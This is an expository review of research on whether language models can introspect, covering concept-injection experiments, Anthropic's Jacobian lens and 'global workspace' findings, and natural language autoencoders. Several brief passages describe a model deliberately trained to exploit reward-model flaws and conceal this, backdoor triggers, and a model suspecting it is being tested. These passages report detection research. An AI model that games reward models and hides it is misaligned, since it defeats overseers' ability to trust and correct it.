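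### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- **Accuracy.** The report describes the state correctly.
- **Grounding.** A different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate, but its report isn't grounded.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report directly, and not through words the model has already written.
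- **Metacognitive representation.** The report comes from a further internal state that is about the first one. Suppose an injection gives the model an urge to say "love". It may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then give in to the urge. It has registered nothing about its own state before it writes the word.

The yes-or-no question tests the last criterion indirectly. A bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model claim that someone has injected a thought. To make that claim, the model seems to need an intermediate signal that its state does not fit the context. Lindsey acknowledges that he has not identified such a signal.

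He did test some simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model might also claim to detect an injection because that lets it talk about bread. When the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

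The model also sometimes reported an injection when the vector had no known meaning. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors, and at that strength the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, such as (−1, 1) in the example, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. The words the model named in these cases, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. They can't be marked right or wrong, because nobody knows what, if anything, a reversed bread vector represents.

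What an ordinary concept vector represents is also less certain than the method suggests. The evidence that a vector represents bread, for example, is that it comes from a prompt about bread and makes the model talk about bread. But Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to discuss bread, so it could partly represent the intention to discuss bread. He acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings he didn't intend.

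### Thoughts, text and intentions

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. An injected concept therefore doesn't have to replace the model's record of the text. But the Opus models did much worse without "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

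The third experiment concerned intentions. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the bread vector into the activations from before the reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason, much like the man who explained a choice he had not made. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread only after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, and not only on whether the word suits the text.

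This effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, an earlier layer than in the first two experiments. Lindsey infers that the model probably uses several narrow mechanisms and may have no general ability to inspect itself.

Finally, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. Their activations were more similar to the aquarium vector than when he told them not to think about aquariums, although even then the similarity was usually above normal. This shows some control over internal states, but Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection.

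### Three thousand apples

Lindsey counted a trial as a success when the model both detected an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured these separately in two large open models, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. They injected each concept at many layers and strengths, in more than 87,000 trials.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
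| Named the right concept, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Claimed detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The rates exclude incoherent replies, which became more common with stronger injections. None of the thirty control trials produced a false positive, but the underlying false-positive rate could still be over 9 per cent. This uncertainty matters little where the detection rate is 54 per cent, but more at layers where it is close to 4 per cent.

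Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times and said "apple" in 3,542 of them. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the injected concept was. If they had read the concept imperfectly, we would expect near misses, such as "snow" for "frosts". Qwen also answers "apple" with 97 per cent probability when told to "Name a word", so it may be falling back on a typical noun.

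Three further experiments separated naming from detection:

- In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept, such as "Bread". At one layer this hint raised correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. Without an injection, the hint never led either model to claim detection.
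- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured when the names appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. The continuing injection then pushes the reply towards the right word, unless the model has already guessed "apple". On this account, a correct name, like the urge to say "love" in Lindsey's example, depends on the injected content but doesn't require the model to represent that content as its own thought. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain their behaviour after the fact.

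Their controls also make the detection rates harder to interpret. At many layers, injected models said that *another* model had received an injection as often as they said it of themselves. At layer 30, where first-person detection was high, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials at one injection strength. It also agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, Qwen reported its own injection more often than it made any of these other claims, so it probably does detect some injections, but the 53.9 per cent rate overstates how often because Qwen also tends to say yes to strange questions.

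### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

Gemma3-27B, an open model, normally denies having injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to find features that may explain how an injection overcomes this denial. "Gate" features push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and so weaken the denial.

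To test the gates, Macar and colleagues injected concepts while holding the gates at the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To measure naming separately, they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something. Fixing the gates this way reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming must rely mostly on other parts of the network.

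Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates. This would explain how detection can depend on the concept even though the resulting signal contains little information about it. Gemma detected injections of "trees" 97 per cent of the time and never detected "monuments". The evidence for the carriers is weaker than the evidence for the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the most influential ones had only a modest effect on detection.

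Macar and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors are detectable simply because they push the model in one direction, towards answering "yes". If so, adding the difference between two concept vectors might trigger detection, but adding the reverse of that difference would move the model towards "no". In 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, both the difference and its reverse triggered detection, so a single direction can't explain all of the detection.

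A model's ability to detect injected concepts seems to depend on post-training, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a concept in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers released copies from several stages of training. The copy trained to imitate example replies still could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the model could tell them apart, with almost no false positives and a moderate number of correct detections.

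Post-training may also teach models to deny having internal states, so a low detection rate may partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction involved in refusing requests, Gemma's detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector that, when added permanently, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false positives.

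### Evidence that the concept gets through

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information about the concept than the answers of "apple" suggest. They fixed the text of the first part of a conversation and injected the concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed that part. They then removed the injection and asked their question. A transformer stores some results of processing earlier words, so the injection could affect the answer only through those stored results.

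By default, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. With the document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. They used the logit lens, which applies the table that scores possible next words to the residual stream at an earlier layer, rather than reading the model's final answer. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect identification. At layer 62 of 64, the top-scoring concept was correct in 99.9 per cent of cases for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Much of this information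 disappeared in the last layers.

Across 24 prompts, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68). This suggests that the two share a mechanism, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald. But two larger models showed no significant correlation, and in the 32B model, the prompts that gave the best identification left detection at chance. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist after an injection without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. So the concept survives in the activations, but it is still unclear whether the model uses it when claiming to have detected something.

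Prompts had other odd effects. The 32B model detected concepts best when it read a stretch of meaningless filler text and was then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Telling the model, falsely, that researchers had altered its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

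### Detecting an anomaly or detecting a thought

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two conditions by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody changed the activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to respond to any unusual state, whatever caused it.

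Singh and colleagues think introspection in a strong sense requires one state to represent another. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The program could be very accurate without monitoring anything *as* its own state. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a weaker standard in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change internally and doesn't just translate it into words.

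This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "introspection". A mechanism that detects any anomaly is of limited use for determining what an activation is about. It may correctly signal that a state is unusual, but an outsider would still have to find out whether the state is about bread.

Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model which word was affected. A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help a model identify the right word. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters were correct in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten words. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below chance. However, the experiment used the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so the figures don't describe a typical concept.

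They traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the separate parts of an attention block. "Gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" help choose the position. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another word, the models usually named that word instead. Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma3-27B. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model that has to say where an earlier change occurred must use attention to carry information about it from one word to another.

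Other tests of small models have found no such ability. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Altered runs received a higher detection score than unaltered ones 50.07 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50. Yet in the two models where he tested this, a linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered activations with accuracies of 75 and 95.8 per cent. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that when an injection makes small models more likely to say yes, the whole increase comes from a general shift towards affirmative answers.

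Zou and colleagues' models were similar in size to Ferrara's, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. Zou and colleagues had tuned the layer, strength and choice of concepts to make injections easy to locate, and they asked the models to choose among ten possible positions. Ferrara asked a more open question about changes that the models had less basis for predicting.

### Training a model to name what it contains

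If a model contains the information but doesn't report it, training might teach it to. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on 40 concepts. He injected each concept only at the last word, or piece of a word, in the prompt, and trained the model to reply that it detected a thought about that concept. Half of the training examples had no injection, and for these the correct reply was a denial.

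Before training, the model named the right concept in one of 240 trials. Afterwards it named 17 of 20 new concepts at the best injection strength, with no false positives in 60 control trials. At the highest strength it still reported detecting a concept 95 per cent of the time but named only 11 of the 20, partly because it began repeating itself.

This is much better than Opus 4.1's 20 per cent, though the tasks differ and there were only 20 concepts. It also shows that a report can depend on the injected content, since a model that detected only that something was unusual could not name a volcano or an octopus. Rivera doesn't claim that his model has a metacognitive representation. The model may have just learned to translate vectors into words. If so, its success would be evidence that the content is recoverable, as a probe's would be, but little evidence of what the model could report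 before training.

### From injected to ordinary states

An injected concept has no basis in the text the model is reading, and detection seems to depend on this mismatch. When a model reads a bread recipe, its activations presumably also carry information about bread, but that information fits the context, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would have nothing to detect. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter injection in training and suggests that whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose.

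When researchers test a model's ordinary states, an outsider can often guess the content from the text, which is the problem injection was meant to solve. In one earlier method, researchers sorted a model's unaltered activations into two groups, gave the model some examples, and asked it to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the input words could do as well as Llama-3.1-8B. When they chose groups that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group. Experimenters must therefore either find ordinary content that can't be guessed from the text or accept an artificial state.

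Lindsey's experiment on intentions avoids some of this difficulty. In ordinary use, users do write words into a model's replies, and the model labels those words as not its own without any injection. The injection only shows what that judgement depends on. The experiment is evidence that models use information about their earlier states in normal operation, at least to judge whether an output was their own.

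Ordinary states also contain more than one concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. When a real image was present, the models often reported the injected concept as something visible in it. Replacing the image's activations with those of a plain grey image restored correct reports when done early in the network, but not later. A report can thus depend on a state's content and still be wrong about where that content came from. Lindsey's models distinguished injected thoughts from text, but this may not carry over to richer inputs.

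Lindsey thinks his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, but they don't directly address phenomenal consciousness. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that a state can change a model's behaviour with little effect on its reports, even when the state is one that seems to raise the question of phenomenal consciousness. Injecting directions associated with pain changed the model's behaviour, and a decoder could still find the injected state in the activations where the answer formed. Yet the model's reports exceeded those in matched control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

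## The activations a language model can put into words

The experiment with pain directions suggests that a model can use a state it doesn't describe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to measure how much of an activation a model can report. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the model uses a small part of the activation for its reports and for much of its silent reasoning.

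### Naming a state by what it makes the model say

Their decoder, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates, each showing how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Researchers build and use the lens as follows:

1. They run the model on a prompt and calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at one layer would change each number in the final residual stream, at the same word and at every later word.
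2. They average these tables over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives one table, *J*, for each layer.
3. They multiply a new activation *h* by *J* to estimate what *h* usually contributes to the final layer.
4. They normalise the result and multiply it by *W*, the table with which the model itself scores every entry in its vocabulary.

The scores are therefore *W* norm(*Jh*), and the highest-scoring words are the lens's reading of the activation.

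The averaging matters because a state's effects depend on the prompt. A state about spiders might lead to "8" after a question about legs and to "silk" after a question about webs. Averaged over many prompts, these specific effects should largely cancel out and leave a general tendency to say "spider".

The older logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, leaves out *J*, as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates. Suppose the activation at some layer is (1, 3), and the vocabulary table scores "cat" by the first number and "snow" by the second. The logit lens gives "snow". But if later layers usually swap the two numbers, the activation reaches the end as (3, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives "cat". The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens is less reliable in earlier ones. Rotating the whole residual stream would change *J* and *W* together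 and leave the ranking the same, so the Jacobian lens doesn't depend on which coordinates the model learned in training.

Each vocabulary entry has its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. In the example, the lens vector for "cat" is (0, 1). A model has more lens vectors than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations could reproduce any activation in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few lens vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that such combinations can produce. An activation's J-space part is the closest match to it in this set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that part. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and they explain less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random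 directions would.

### A small part with most of the effect

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the lens vector for "Soccer" with an equal component along the vector for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. This is not very surprising, because lens vectors are defined by their influence on the model's words. It is less clear whether changing other parts of the model's representation of rugby would have worked as well.

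To find out, the researchers made concept vectors the way Lindsey did for bread, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part separately, scaling both to the same size, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

The researchers made a similar comparison using questions with an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they built a vector for the unstated step from other prompts that implied it, without using the lens. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of their variance.

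| Swapped component | New item among the five likeliest answers | Top answer changed to fit the new step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder has an effect by itself. Later layers could use the remainder to reconstruct the concept in the J-space. The researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens vectors at their original values at every word and layer. The remainder then lost its effect on naming and most of its effect on reasoning.

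A part with 6 or 7 per cent of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length. Scaling both parts to the same size in the naming test therefore made the J-space part stronger, relative to the remainder, than it normally is. This probably doesn't explain the gap in results. In another test, the researchers injected each part while the model read a question about injected thoughts, and they wrote the opening of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. The remainder rarely made the model name the concept, even at several times the strength. A small share of the variance doesn't have to mean a small share of the information, since a number that changes little can still determine an answer.

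The injection test measures whether the model can name an injected concept, which Lederman and Mahowald found to be largely separate from detecting the injection. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which had already ranked high in the lens while the model was reading the prompt. A wrong answer about an injected thought may therefore still reflect a state the model was in. The researchers also switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best carry lens vectors from one word to another. This cut the share of injected concepts that the model reported from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

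### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation, but when they applied the lens partway through "crookedly", the readings in successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the readings switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing.

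As Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number changed from 21 to 42 to 49 across the layers. These are the results of the steps, but the lens doesn't show how the model calculated them. A model might therefore be able to report that it had reached 21 and still wrongly explain how it added 4 and 17, as Haiku did with 36 and 59.

The model only partly controlled these states. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept while copying, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People have the same difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

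Other information guides the model's output without appearing in the lens. In one test, a passage broke off where the next word should be an adjective. When the model was asked to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top lens words anywhere in the passage. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three points in the same passage. The model used the grammar in both cases, but the label "adjective" entered the J-space only when the model had to name the part of speech.

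An experiment on line lengths shows that this difference affects the output. To continue a passage divided into lines of similar length, a model has to track how long the lines are. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model's answer was 46, and the same edit changed it to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the edit changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages.

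Asking a model a question can bring content into the J-space, so a correct answer doesn't show that the content was available before the question. Block's drill example has the same problem, but with a language model, researchers can use the lens to check for the content before they ask.

### Tasks that use the J-space and tasks that bypass it

If the J-space holds content for general use, one edit should affect many different tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. A single edit would not have changed all four answers if the model used a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The full results are more mixed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced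 the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. They failed most often when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, as number words did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

The model does some tasks without using the J-space, even when it contains relevant information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

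"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so an observer could not have told from the list of words which tasks depended on it. This illustrates the distinction in Harding's account of representation between carrying information and using it. The result also weakens the objection that lens vectors affect reports only because researchers define them by their effect on output, since the swap did not change how the model continued a passage, which is also output.

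For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each word over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text hardly changed. Scores for translation and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

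### Comparison with the global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, inspired these experiments. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the processors for speech, planning and other tasks. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long connections broadcast the information. They expect information to enter the workspace suddenly, in a process they call ignition. A stimulus just too weak to notice produces activity that soon dies away, whereas a slightly stronger one sets off widespread, lasting activity after about a quarter of a second.

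Dehaene and Naccache (2026), among the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the research before publication, call it a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In their view, a conscious machine must make information globally available and monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. For example, when the researchers told the model not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent in a version without post-training. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the model's failure to follow it.

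The first draft of the commentary objected that nobody had shown ignition in the model and that 25 concepts at once seemed too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments.

The researchers tested for ignition by blending the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. They measured this change without the lens.

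Researchers tested capacity by giving the model long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens after the model had read only the first few. The lens seems to have been showing the single idea "animals" as many different words. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas, but think it is unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

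They also suggested a test of deliberate control. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected its ability to name France. But when it had to name a different country, it failed about five times as often.

The brain's workspace, however, relies on loops that keep a thought active, whereas a transformer processes each word in a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a series of layers can do the work of several cycles round a loop, and that a model can read back what it has written. The J-space also has no neurons of its own, because its directions use the same neurons as the model's other representations. Dehaene and Naccache consider this largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious. They give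 more weight to the model's lack of a body and lasting memories, which probably leaves it without a continuous self.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious about the word "workspace". In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but weaker evidence that these form a unified stream, in which each affects what enters next. They add that the full theory also requires specialised modules for the workspace to connect, and that Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the model has any.

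Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects. This makes it less remarkable that many parts of the network respond to them, and each direction might produce its effects through a separate mechanism. The attention heads that carry lens vectors suggest a shared mechanism, but the published scores are averages, so these heads may carry only parts of the J-space. The experiments with unstated steps are harder to explain by selection alone, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that makes a model say "ant" should also make it answer "6".

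### Limits of the lens

The lens can only identify concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A concept without a short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the method to phrases.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. If a model represented a red cup to the left of a green one, the lens might give "red", "green", "cup" and "left", which would fit a green cup to the left of a red one equally well. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-space may have such structure that their method can't detect. The lens therefore recovers some of what a state is about, but not the structure that makes a perception's content seem definite.

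In the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or an average over so many later layers may be too crude to find what is there. The experiment with blended countries suggests the boundary is real, since the activations changed at about the same depth when examined without the lens. But it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could report. The researchers also can't make sense of some readings from the middle layers.

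Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the findings with two junior researchers. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and built their lens from 25 prompts. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and instructions to think about a concept had moderate success. The multilingual tests, in which the unstated step appears in English although the prompt is in another language, worked, but the tests of arithmetic and rhyme planning did not. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated step, so the model may not have been reasoning in steps.

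Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suggests the failures may come from mistakes by his team, a weaker model or questions that were too easy. For example, the directions for France and Paris may be so closely related that a model can get from one to the other without a separate step. But the failures mostly concern silent reasoning, so the evidence for that part of the theory still comes mainly from Claude. Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

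Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test in other ways. One example that impressed him involved a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the programs that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the model's top 25 lens words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the secret objective, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had it. An outsider can therefore sometimes recover content that a model conceals. Nanda doubts that this will always work on ordinary models, because such narrow training can make a model represent the subject of its training everywhere.

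### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues edited activations to test report, reasoning and the control of action, the three parts of access consciousness. The J-space is therefore better evidence for access consciousness in a language model than the model's own statements would be. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found so far. But they only modestly raise their estimate of the probability that these models have experiences.

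Their reason is that global workspace theory comes from comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons can show what distinguishes the two within a human brain, but they may miss conditions that every human brain meets, such as being made of living cells or regulating a body. A language model could have a workspace and lack one of these conditions. Dehaene and Naccache reject this framing and expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear once scientists have explained in enough detail how conscious information is processed. Both sides can accept every measurement of the J-space, so more measurements of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. Anthropic states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

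One experiment seems to bear more directly on experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness while they removed the strongest lens vectors in some of the middle layers. The descriptions stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical. The same happened when they asked it to imagine how a person feels opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space evidently supplies the vivid language in both cases, even though Claude was describing someone else's experience in the second.

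## A translator trained to turn activations into text

The Jacobian lens can list "red", "green", "cup" and "left", but its list doesn't show which cup is on the left. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a decoder that produces sentences, which can express that relation. Nobody knows in general what an activation is about, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) could not train the decoder on examples of correct readings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they instead had a second network turn each description back into an activation and measured how close the result came to the original.

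### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes three copies of one language model:

1. The target model stays fixed. Researchers run it on a text and record the residual stream at one word, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description. It never sees the original text. It writes four or five short passages.
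3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an activation.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so a description doesn't have to convey how long the vector was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

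1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Leaving the scaling aside, suppose there are two activations, (4, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (3, 2), and each has a squared distance of 2 from it. If the reconstructor produces (3.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5), each squared error is 0.5, so the fraction is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always produced the average would score 0.

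An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and suggest what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these suggestions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the suggestions. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to reduce its error on the verbaliser's current descriptions, while reinforcement learning made the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. By the end, the pairs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

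Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to what the activation means. The descriptions are readable because training starts from Claude's summaries and penalises the verbaliser for drifting from their style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though the variance explained went up.

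### What the missing variance could hide

The reconstructions miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. Some of that may be noise, but the J-space experiments showed that a small share of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's answers, so the missing part could easily include a concealed aim or an intermediate result. The fraction of variance explained also doesn't closely track the quality of the descriptions. The pair for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the Haiku pairs but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions conveyed.

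Each pair also reads only one layer. Anthropic trained one model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while descriptions from a later layer mentioned many of the model's odd habits but not what connected them. Some information may not be expressible at all. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

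Descriptions can also omit something the model is about to write or has just written. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions for neighbouring words didn't mention the suspicion. So if a description doesn't mention a topic, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found with other methods in Haiku 3.5. To test it, the researchers edited the description:

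1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
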